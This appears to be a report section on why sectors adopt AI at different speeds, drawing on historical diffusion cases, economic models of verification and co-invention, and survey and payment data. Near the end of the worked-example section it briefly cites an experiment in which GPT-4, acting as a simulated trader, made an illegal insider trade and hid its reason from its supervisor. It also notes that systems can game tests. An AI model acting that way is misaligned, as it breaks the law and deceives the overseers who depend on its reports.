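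These obstacles help explain why AT&T started late, but the company had a workable method by the 1920s and still took another half century to finish. The Depression and the Second World War were too short to explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross point to the size of local markets. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about half a million and 45,000 have just over a billion. Manual switching became much harder as a city grew, while operators in a small town could still manage. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, against 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones.

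Some small independent companies had instead installed automatic equipment in rural exchanges first, because those exchanges were hard to staff with operators around the clock. In Chicago, the same equipment solved a problem of complexity. A ranking of markets by their suitability for a technology therefore depends on what buyers want it for.

American regulation is an unlikely cause of AT&T's slowness to automate. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, but regulators set its rates to allow a return on capital, which gave it a reason to buy expensive equipment. Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, were just as slow. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991. These cases don't show whether competition would have sped things up, since a single provider dominated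 in all three countries.

### The cases side by side

The table measures time from when each technology first worked well enough for ordinary use. Dates and intervals marked "est." come from interpolation or a fitted curve, except those for unit drive, which come from engineers' accounts because nobody collected national figures. For corn, "half" means half of the state's eventual adoption ceiling.

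| Technology | Sector or place | Workable | Half adopted | Years between | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, any arrangement | US factories | 1885 | 1918 (est.) | 33 (est.) | Old plants still worked; cheap power came late |
| A motor on each machine | US factories | 1900 (est.) | 1920s (est.) | 20–30 (est.) | New layouts and machine tools |
| Computers and software | 62 US sectors | 1971 | No meaningful half | – | Possibly waiting for lower prices |
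| Hybrid corn | Iowa | 1933 | 1938 (est.) | 5 (est.) | Farmers needed time to see the benefit |
| Hybrid corn | Georgia | 1946 (est.) | 1952 (est.) | 6 (est.) | Smaller gain per farm |
| Dial telephones | Bell System | 1917 | 1936 (est.) | 19 (est.) | Links to other tasks; little gain in small towns |

Earlier technologies took anywhere from about five to more than thirty years to go from a workable product to half adoption. Gaps between users of the same technology in one country can be just as large. Georgia was 14 years behind Iowa in adopting hybrid corn, and Santa Catalina Island got dial telephones almost 59 years after Norfolk. A single "adoption lag" figure for AI in the United States would hide such differences.

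These cases can't show how common such gaps are. Historians write about slow technologies because slowness needs explaining, and Feigenbaum and Gross call theirs "a cautionary tale". They also mention that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century, because doctors could use them without significantly changing medical practice. Jovanovic and Rousseau's data have less of this bias, since they cover industries that were quick as well as slow, but electricity and computing are still two of the most successful technologies in history. At most, the cases show that gaps of several decades can happen even when the technology works and the firm is large and well run.

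Much of the delay was also sensible, because the early version was worse than what it replaced. AT&T would have gained nothing by installing Strowger's switch in 1890, and a farmer in Georgia would have been foolish to plant seed bred for Iowa. Measuring from the first workable product removes much of this delay. The lag for dial telephones falls from 47 years to 19. Georgia's lag for hybrid corn falls to 6 years, from 19 when counted from the Iowa and Indiana stations' first large distribution in 1933. Some of the remaining delay was sensible too, such as keeping a steam-powered factory until it wore out. But people also took time to see what a technology was good for. For years, engineers argued about how much power electric motors would save, when the real benefit was higher output. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit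 drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

The cause of a delay matters more for predicting the spread of AI than whether the delay was sensible. Better models can remove delays caused by poor performance, possibly quickly. A sector that lacks a suitable product may have to wait for one as long as other markets look more profitable. Old equipment will probably delay AI less than it delayed electricity, because a firm can often add AI to the computers it already owns without rebuilding its premises. The closest parallel to the telephone exchange is a task that many other people's work depends on. A hospital diagnosis, for example, affects treatment, billing and legal responsibility, and a more accurate model does not by itself reorganize any of these.

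## Economic models of why some sectors adopt sooner

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that a general purpose technology gives its users an opportunity rather than a finished solution. Co-invention, the work users do to develop their own applications of the technology, therefore matters a great deal.

### Co-invention

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory contains a feedback loop. When a general-purpose technology improves, users gain more from inventing ways to apply it, and when users invent more, producers gain more from improving the technology further. The theory assumes that this co-invention is expensive and that it costs some users more than others. For AI, the theory implies that industries with lower co-invention costs will adopt first. Producers then have the most reason to improve AI for their existing customers, so the early industries may pull further ahead.

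Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economists have concentrated on these costs and neglected what each technology is good for. They reinterpret a study of internet use at 86,879 American business sites in 2000. Advanced systems, such as software for managing a whole company's operations, were more common in big cities, where firms could find experts to adapt them. Email and web browsing, which needed little adaptation, were slightly more common in small towns and rural areas, where firms gained most from cheap communication with the outside world. Someone who looked only at co-invention costs would have expected email to be more common in big cities.

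In their account, the benefit of AI is cheaper prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. Better predictions lead to better decisions, but when several people's decisions are linked, changing one can upset another. They illustrate this with a model that Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built from 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital. The model predicted heart attacks better than the doctors did. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, for about $28,000.

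Agrawal and colleagues assign rough payoffs to these choices. For a patient with a 15% chance of a heart attack, doctors and administrators both prefer to start with the stress test. Suppose a better model sorts patients into some with almost no risk and others with a 50% risk. For a patient at 50%, the doctors still prefer the stress test (a payoff of $125,450 against $122,000), but the administrators prefer to go straight to catheterisation ($9,250 against about $8,560). For a patient at 99%, both would skip the stress test. The better model has therefore created a dispute, and the hospital may need new billing or liability arrangements to settle it. Administrators who foresee this may not buy the model, which may then never collect the data that would make it accurate enough to end the dispute. The payoffs are invented, so they illustrate how such a conflict could arise but don't measure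 how often it does.

Co-invention was easier for companies such as Google and Amazon, which already had the data and could change their own processes quickly. Banks also adopted AI early, but mainly to detect fraud, which required little change to the rest of their work.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms invest in co-invention before they benefit from it, and official statistics miss most of that investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this distorts measured productivity. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for two years to redesign how everyone works. Output and measured productivity both fall by 10%, even though the ten workers are building something valuable. When they return to production, output rises to 20% above its original level. The statistics attribute this entire rise, a third from the low point, to productivity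 because they never counted the redesign as an investment. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses stock prices to estimate the size of the hidden investment. If investors value a firm at much more than the cost of its equipment and buildings, part of the difference may be the value of training, software and redesigned work. In the published version of the paper, adjusting for hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software raised the estimated level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The method assumes that stock prices are about right, which is doubtful during a technology boom.

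The dip can also be a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers became less productive at first when they introduced industrial AI. They also had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests that they were struggling to adjust. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. The AI systems in this study were mostly from before ChatGPT, but there is some sign of the same pattern since. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a J-curve in profit margins as large American companies moved from no AI to deep use of it, but no link between AI and revenue per employee.

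The J-curve predicts that sectors needing the most redesign will have the longest dips. That makes the theory hard to test early, because a sector that is investing for a large payoff and one that is wasting money can have the same disappointing productivity figures for years.

### Five differences between sectors

Sectors differ in how much harm an undetected error does. Recommending the wrong book does very little harm, whereas a wrong drug dose can kill someone. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI companies, treats this harm separately from the length of a task. Coding can involve long chains of steps, but a programmer can run tests, see what failed and try again. A driving manoeuvre is short, but nobody can retry it after a crash.

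The paper's equations show that retries lower the accuracy an AI needs at each step. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the user wants all of them right 95% of the time. With one attempt per step, the AI has to get each step right 99.9% of the time. If the user can detect each mistake and the AI gets up to two more attempts at each step, 90% accuracy per attempt is enough. This assumes that later attempts are as likely to succeed as the first, which won't hold if the model keeps making the same mistake. Even so, the effect of retries helps explain why a model can be useful to programmers long before it is reliable enough for work that allows only one attempt.

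The cost of checking also varies. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) express it as:

cost to verify = w · t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the true result is known, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, reports some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. Experience helps an expert judge without waiting, but if an expert with twice the experience also earns twice the wage, checking is no cheaper. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

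Checking a specialist's work usually takes another specialist. As *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) points out, it takes a physician to spot an invented drug dosage and an attorney to recognise a fabricated citation, so an organisation can't use cheap general reviewers. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that agents reduce the cost of putting work together much more than the cost of defending it. If checking is expensive only because nobody has built good tools for it, this obstacle to adoption should shrink as the tools improve.

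Adopting AI is more expensive and riskier for physical work than for digital work. A software firm can copy an AI system to every employee's computer and test it on copies of its files. A builder has to buy a robot for each site, and a badly poured foundation is difficult to undo. *Decoding AI Diffusion* (Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng, 2025), a framework for comparing sectors, therefore lists dependence on robotics and other immature technologies as a factor that slows adoption. A sector's office work should then change before its physical work does, so a hospital's billing department may be years ahead of its operating theatre.

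Regulation and liability can delay the adoption of AI even where it does the work well. A law may reserve a task for a licensed person, or a court may hold a professional responsible for the software's mistakes. Forecasts often leave out these barriers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects economic growth, does not yet include rules that could keep AI from doing the work of lawyers or judges, although it lists them as a possible bottleneck. Liability makes a careful firm slower to adopt, but firms that do not have to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to adopt too soon.

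The remaining difference is competitive pressure. Cowen (2024), in *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*, contrasts sectors where organisations can easily go out of business with sectors where they rarely do. He predicts that programming consultancies that fail to keep up with AI will go out of business within a year or two. A state university that teaches badly may lose some students but will probably still exist decades later, and a tenured professor can refuse to use AI until retirement. Cowen puts much of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector among the slow adopters. He expects people there to use AI to save themselves effort, but he thinks their institutions will face little pressure to reorganise around it.

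These differences can have opposite effects on adoption, and they also vary within a sector. Hodak and colleagues compare two parts of finance. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, have modern systems and face intense competition, so the framework predicts fast adoption. It predicts slower and patchier change in retail banks, which have old computer systems, heavier regulation and more cautious cultures. But the framework doesn't weight its factors, so it can't be used to work out how much competition would outweigh a strict regulator.

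### Weak links

One task that AI can't do may hold back a whole process. If a job has ten one-hour steps and AI does five of them instantly, the job takes five hours instead of ten. If AI does nine, the job takes one hour. Most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last few steps, and as long as a person has to do one of them, the job will take at least an hour, however fast AI is at the others.

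Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another, so the scarcest task limits total output. They estimate that 87% of American business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines improving at their historical rate. They project that annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if past patterns continue. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would explode, but not until around 2060. They measured which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

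Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this argument. The argument depends heavily on how long some tasks will still need humans. If AI could soon do every step of a job, including the physical ones, weak links would delay the gains only briefly. The argument is stronger for a single sector over the next few years, because many jobs still include a step that needs a person's hands or signature.

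The order of the steps matters as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final output. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, whether it covers one step or three, and the AI repeats any work that fails. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, checking three steps separately takes about 63 minutes of a person's time on average, and checking them as a single chain takes about 23. If it gets each step right only half the time, the chain takes 160 minutes and the separate checks take 120. Small improvements in an AI model may therefore change nothing for a while and then lead a firm to reorganise suddenly, which is another reason for a J-curve.

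Demirer and colleagues find, in data on how people use Anthropic's models, that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps and does less of the work in processes where the steps suited to it are scattered. By this reasoning, software development should adopt AI early partly because writing code, running it and fixing it follow one another on the same computer. In a clinic, a physical examination or a talk with the patient interrupts the digital steps.

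Gans and Goldfarb reach a related result in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that the qualities of tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Automating one task then changes the value of automating the others, and a firm may have to automate several at once or none.

### A worked example

Most of these mechanisms fit into one rule. A firm adopts AI for a task when:

V > C + p·m·L + R/N

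V is the value to the firm of having AI do the task once, mainly the labour it saves. C is the cost of checking the output. The AI makes an error with probability p, the check misses a share m of the errors, and each missed error costs the firm L. R is the cost of reorganising the work, spread over N tasks. The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to a code change with automatic tests, a legal filing and a drug dose.

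| | Code change | Legal filing | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the task (V) | $60 | $600 | $12 |
| Checking cost (C) | $5 | $250 | $10 |
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Share of errors missed (m) | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Loss per missed error (L) | $500 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss (p·m·L) | $5 | $400 | $20 |
| Share of reorganisation (R/N) | $5 | $50 | $4 |
| Total cost | $15 | $700 | $34 |
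| Adopts? | Yes | No | No |
| Total cost with half the errors | $12.50 | $500 | $24 |
| Adopts with half the errors? | Yes | Yes | No |

The software firm adopts from the start and gains little from a better model. The law firm adopts when the error rate halves. The hospital wouldn't adopt even if the model made no errors, because checking and reorganisation alone cost $14 for a task worth $12. Using the model saves the hospital's pharmacists almost no time, because they have to work out every dose again.

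The hospital could drop the check, but that would be worthwhile only if the error rate fell from 1 in 500 to below 1 in 25,000. Proving such a rate is slow because it would take about 75,000 doses in a row without an error. This follows from a statistical rule of thumb that n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

In the law firm example, a slightly better AI can make the final product worse. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.6%, the $250 check costs more than the losses it prevents, so a firm that follows the rule stops checking. The share of filings that go to court with an undetected error then jumps from about 1 in 320 to about 1 in 64, a fivefold increase. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that jumps of this kind are a general feature of costly checking. In their model, a worker chooses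 how much work to give the AI and how carefully to check it, and a tiny change in skill can move the worker from careful checking to none. The worker's choice is rational, but it may hurt the employer, which can lose much more from an error than the worker does.

A firm's size also affects whether it adopts. The reorganisation cost of $50 per filing is based on the law firm spending $50,000 and spreading it over 1,000 filings. A firm with only 100 filings would have to recover $500 on each and would not adopt even if errors were halved.

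The rule overstates the loss from adopting AI because it ignores the errors people already make. A firm that subtracted the cost of its own staff's errors would calculate a lower expected loss, perhaps below zero, so the law firm might adopt immediately. The hospital would adopt with the full check only if its staff's errors cost it more than $22 a dose. At $200,000 an error, that is more than about one harmful error in every 9,000 doses.

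### Whether better AI would shorten the delays

Halving the error rate changes only one term of the rule, but AI may reduce the others as well. A coding agent can lower the cost of reorganisation by helping connect a new system to old databases. AI can also check work. When each check cost $10, the hospital would not adopt at any error rate. If an automatic checker cut that cost to $2 and missed no more errors than the pharmacist, the hospital would adopt once the error rate fell from 0.2% to just under 0.06%.

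Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can give false confidence, because two models may miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, together they still miss 10%. To find out which case applies, a hospital would need people who can recognise the errors.

Better models don't automatically reduce legal responsibility. If the law requires a pharmacist to approve each dose, the hospital must keep paying for that check until lawmakers change the rule. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to offer insurance against a model's mistakes, but an insurer would still want evidence of how often those mistakes happen.

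Tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down, is another obstacle. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks worse without being able to explain how. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to learn more of this knowledge as firms record more of their work. But they also see a risk that if AI takes over junior work, fewer people will be able to check that work a generation later, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it.

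Real-world trials may be the hardest delay to shorten. A better model can design a trial, but measuring a patient's five-year outcome still takes five years. Use also produces the data that developers need to improve a product. *The Task Frontier Race* argues that this feedback is most useful where users can see mistakes and correct them safely. Coding tools could therefore improve quickly because people already use them, while a dosing system improves slowly because hospitals are waiting for a better one. Over the next few years, better AI could shorten the delay in every sector and still widen the gap between sectors.

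### Why early failures may be easier to see

Sectors adopt AI sooner when its work is easy to check and its errors can be reversed. These conditions also make failures easier to notice and less harmful. When an agent breaks a program, a test may fail within minutes and an engineer can restore the old version. So if sectors adopt in the order these models predict, many early alignment failures should appear where people can study them with little harm done. Sectors where a failure could kill someone would mostly adopt later and could draw on some of that experience.

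Competition can break this pattern. Suppose the law firm's clients start leaving for cheaper rivals that use AI, which makes adoption worth another $150 per filing. The firm now adopts at the original error rate of 10%, even though the expected loss on each filing is still $400. Shifting the loss onto someone else has a similar effect. If clients bear half the cost of each missed error, the firm decides as if the error rate had halved, but the errors harm just as many people. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone", and argue that competition pushes firms into it. High-frequency trading is an obvious candidate, because firms compete on speed and can rarely take back a trade.

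Weak links may also let harm spread from fast sectors to slow ones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can stop the whole chain. In his example, an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system.

Checks that are easy to run are also better at finding errors than alignment failures. A system trained to score well on a specific test may do so without doing what the user wanted. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reason from its supervisor. A supervisor who checked only the profits would have found nothing wrong.

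## Surveys and payment records of AI use by sector

About 25% of American businesses with employees used AI in the second half of October 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, according to the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. Most of these businesses use AI for only a few things. Other surveys report far higher rates because they measure something different.

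### The Census Bureau's survey

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. Each panel reports every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau asks each business whether it used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. About one business in ten replies, which gives around 20,000 answers each time. This low response rate would distort the results if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other businesses, and the survey can't show whether they are.

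*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's running table of the Bureau's results, shows the national rate of AI use rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.8% in April 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees.

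### Sector by sector

In spring 2026, 39.7% of information firms (such as software companies and publishers), 33.9% of finance and insurance firms and only about 14% of retailers used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Agriculture, transport and construction also rank low nationally, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's Office for National Statistics found similar differences between sectors in June 2026.

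*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, also gives rates of AI use among workers. These come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks a sample of adults every quarter whether they use generative AI. The table's first column has Census figures from spring 2026, except those for professional services and manufacturing, which are from late 2025. The workers' figures are from November 2025. Figures marked "est." are calculated from the growth rates that Allen reports.

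| Sector | US firms | US workers | UK firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 40% | – | 58% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 63% | – |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% | – |
| Health care and social assistance | 22% | – | – |
| Retail | 14% | – | – |
| Manufacturing | 12% (est.) | 40% (est.) | – |
| Construction | – | – | 13% |
| All sectors | 20% | 41% | 35% |

The gap between sectors is smaller for workers than for firms. In late 2025, finance firms were about 2.5 times as likely as manufacturers to use AI, but finance workers were about 1.6 times as likely as manufacturing workers. One reason may be that a big manufacturer with thousands of AI users counts as a single firm.

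This order mostly fits the economic models, which predict early adoption where work is digital and easy to check. Health care seems to be an exception, since its rate of AI use was slightly above the national one in all 26 surveys in Kent Applied's table. But these figures don't show that doctors rely on AI for diagnosis, because a clinic that drafts its letters with AI counts as a user and the category includes child care. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Allen points out that the official categories also put drug companies under manufacturing.

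### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", wording it had chosen to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, the national rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. Treating the two series as one would make it look as if AI use had grown by nearly three quarters in two months.

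The rewording also changed comparisons between sectors. A factory that used AI for advertising but not on the production line could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen reports that the new wording raised the rate of AI use by 10.6 percentage points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. This implies that the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms went from being almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely, but the gap in percentage points grew from 18 to 21.

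In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and notes that the government formerly called this AI. The Bureau also replaced its list of example techniques, such as machine learning, with a list of example uses, such as coding, pricing and customer service. The unfamiliar name might lead some users to answer no, and the everyday examples might lead others to answer yes.

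So far the new wording seems to have made little difference to the national rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Each panel reports every 12 weeks, so it is fairer to compare each survey with the one 12 weeks earlier. By that measure, the rate rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two surveys with the new wording, and by 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four before them. Any effect is harder to detect in single sectors. The rate for health care went from 24.8% to 27.6% and back to 24.6% in three successive surveys, so random variation could hide a real effect for months.

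### How much firms do with AI

The Census Bureau added more detailed questions between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses replied. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, so many of these firms may not use AI in the work their customers pay for.

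Use was also light among company executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

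British surveys show fast growth in AI use from different starting points. The ONS found that use among firms with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, while the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. A separate government survey found that the share of firms using AI doubled from 16% to 32% in a year, with real estate at 45% (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, found a much higher share, 54%, in a survey of mostly small and medium-sized firms (IT Brief UK, *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged*, 2026).

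### What firms pay for

Payment records show what firms bought, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or idea of what counts as AI. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a customer as an AI adopter in a given month if it paid for an AI product that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers were adopters in October 2026.

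Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), but they are Ramp's own customers, not a random sample of American firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index also leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, and doesn't measure how intensively businesses use AI.

The St. Louis Fed ranks the main industries in Ramp's index. Information and finance lead, followed by manufacturing, retail and health care, with construction and then hotels and restaurants at the bottom. But in the Census figures, health care is ahead of manufacturing and retail. The manufacturers and shops that choose Ramp may be unusually keen on new technology, and clinics may get more of their AI inside software they already pay for, which Ramp would not record as an AI purchase.

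Spending is far more concentrated than adoption. Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm among the top 1% of spenders spent about $10,200, or 625 times as much. The top 1% account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses in the data, and most of them are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital.

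Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If exposure follows spending even roughly, most of the AI activity that could produce a failure is in software work at a small number of firms, although a quarter of all firms use AI. This could change quickly, as customer service and support teams went from 0.8% of the spending assigned to a department in June to 13.3% in October.

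### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

Allen compares three American surveys from the last two months of 2025. The table gives their results and Bonney and colleagues' figure weighted by employment. The bottom two rows come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which supplied the American part of Yotzov and colleagues' data.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
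|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Workers employed by firms that use AI | 32% |
| Workers | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Executives | Workers employed by firms that use language models | 54% |
| Executives | Workers employed by firms that use any AI | 78% |

Part of the spread comes from what each source counts. Suppose a town has nine firms of ten workers each and one firm of 110. If only the large firm uses AI, and 60 of its workers use it themselves, then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 55% of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 30% of its workers use AI themselves. Similarly, in the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most.

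Allen thinks these differences in unit and sample are probably the main reason the estimates vary, but Bonney and colleagues' results suggest they matter less. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and the executives' answers, so most of the gap must have other causes.

One difference between the surveys is their wording. The Census Bureau asks a single question about AI use in the previous two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues count firms that use any of several technologies, including text generation, image creation and machine learning for data processing, so a firm can qualify through a tool that its managers might not think of as AI. Allen suggests that some Census respondents may still think only substantial use counts, as the old question implied.

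Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may know about AI projects that the person filling in a Census form does not. But 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, and counting them all as users would raise the rate only to about 29%. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use because investors and boards want to hear about efficiency, a possibility Allen mentions but does not measure.

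Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that use AI, the workers' survey for the share of people who use it at work, and the executives' figure as an upper limit on how many workers have access to it. The highest published figures come from even narrower groups. Benaich cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisation, but 36% of all respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

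### Is AI spreading faster than the PC and the internet?

Generative AI is still gaining users faster than the personal computer did. Federal Reserve data published with Allen's note show that the share of American adults who use it outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. The share has grown by an average of about 17 percentage points a year since that release, compared with about 7 for the computer in its first three years. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

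Comparing the speed of AI adoption with that of the internet depends heavily on the starting date chosen for the internet. The cross-country studies use 1983, and ten years later only a small minority of Americans were online. Most households could not buy access until the 1990s, and internet adoption looks much faster when measured from then.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, object that such comparisons ignore how cheap AI is and how little many people use it. Newer figures support their objection for the average user. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Both groups had grown by about a third in a year, so the share of users who were daily users stayed about the same. The executives' 1.5 hours a week is less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

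The heaviest users are exceptions to the pattern of low cost and light use. A firm that spends $10,200 per employee each month has made a much larger commitment than most buyers of early computers did. Its use is also growing faster than its spending, because prices are falling. Kharazian reports that the average price of a given amount of AI text fell 21% in a month. Generative AI has reached people faster than the computer did, and a few firms already depend on it heavily. It is still unclear whether it is taking over work faster across the economy, because the comparisons lack matching figures for the hours people spent on early computers.

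### How well firms predict their own use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared these answers with actual use six months later, for surveys between 2023 and 2026. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected, then it was briefly faster, and recently it has been close to what they expected. On average, predictions were within 2 percentage points of the outcome, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

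An error of 2 points is large when few firms use AI. The national rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, an average of about 1.6 points every six months. Someone who always predicted no change would therefore also have been within 2 points on average.

The trade publication TechInformed gives two examples from the study. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. That forecast was close overall, but finance and professional services firms underestimated how fast their own use would grow. If the fastest-adopting sectors keep underestimating their growth, a regulator who relies on firms' plans will be most out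 of date about those sectors.

### What the surveys miss

Few surveys measure how much of a firm's work depends on AI. The ONS added a question about this in June 2026, and among firms that use AI and have ten or more employees, only 10% described their use as extensive. Firms decided what "extensive" meant, so a software company where AI writes most of the code and an estate agent who uses it for every advertisement could give the same answer.

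Adoption surveys also provide little evidence of how much AI does without supervision. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) looked for signs of unsupervised work in the days of the week when Ramp's customers use AI. Agents that worked around the clock would do about a seventh (14%) of their work on Sundays. Sunday's share of the text that AI systems processed for these firms fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as its share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

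The weekly pattern is good evidence about when the work happens but weaker evidence about whether people supervise it. An employee could start an agent on Monday morning and let it take hundreds of actions without checking any. A customer service agent may need no employee and still be quiet on Sundays because few customers write in. Records of what agents do and how often people step in are better evidence about supervision.

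Firms may also not know how their staff use AI. In Bonney and colleagues' data, the firms whose workers used AI in their tasks employed 41% of the workforce. In the workers' survey from the same period, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right only if every worker in those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The workers' survey also includes government employees and the self-employed, but they would have to use AI far more than other people to explain the match. More likely, many employees use AI without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey for their firm.

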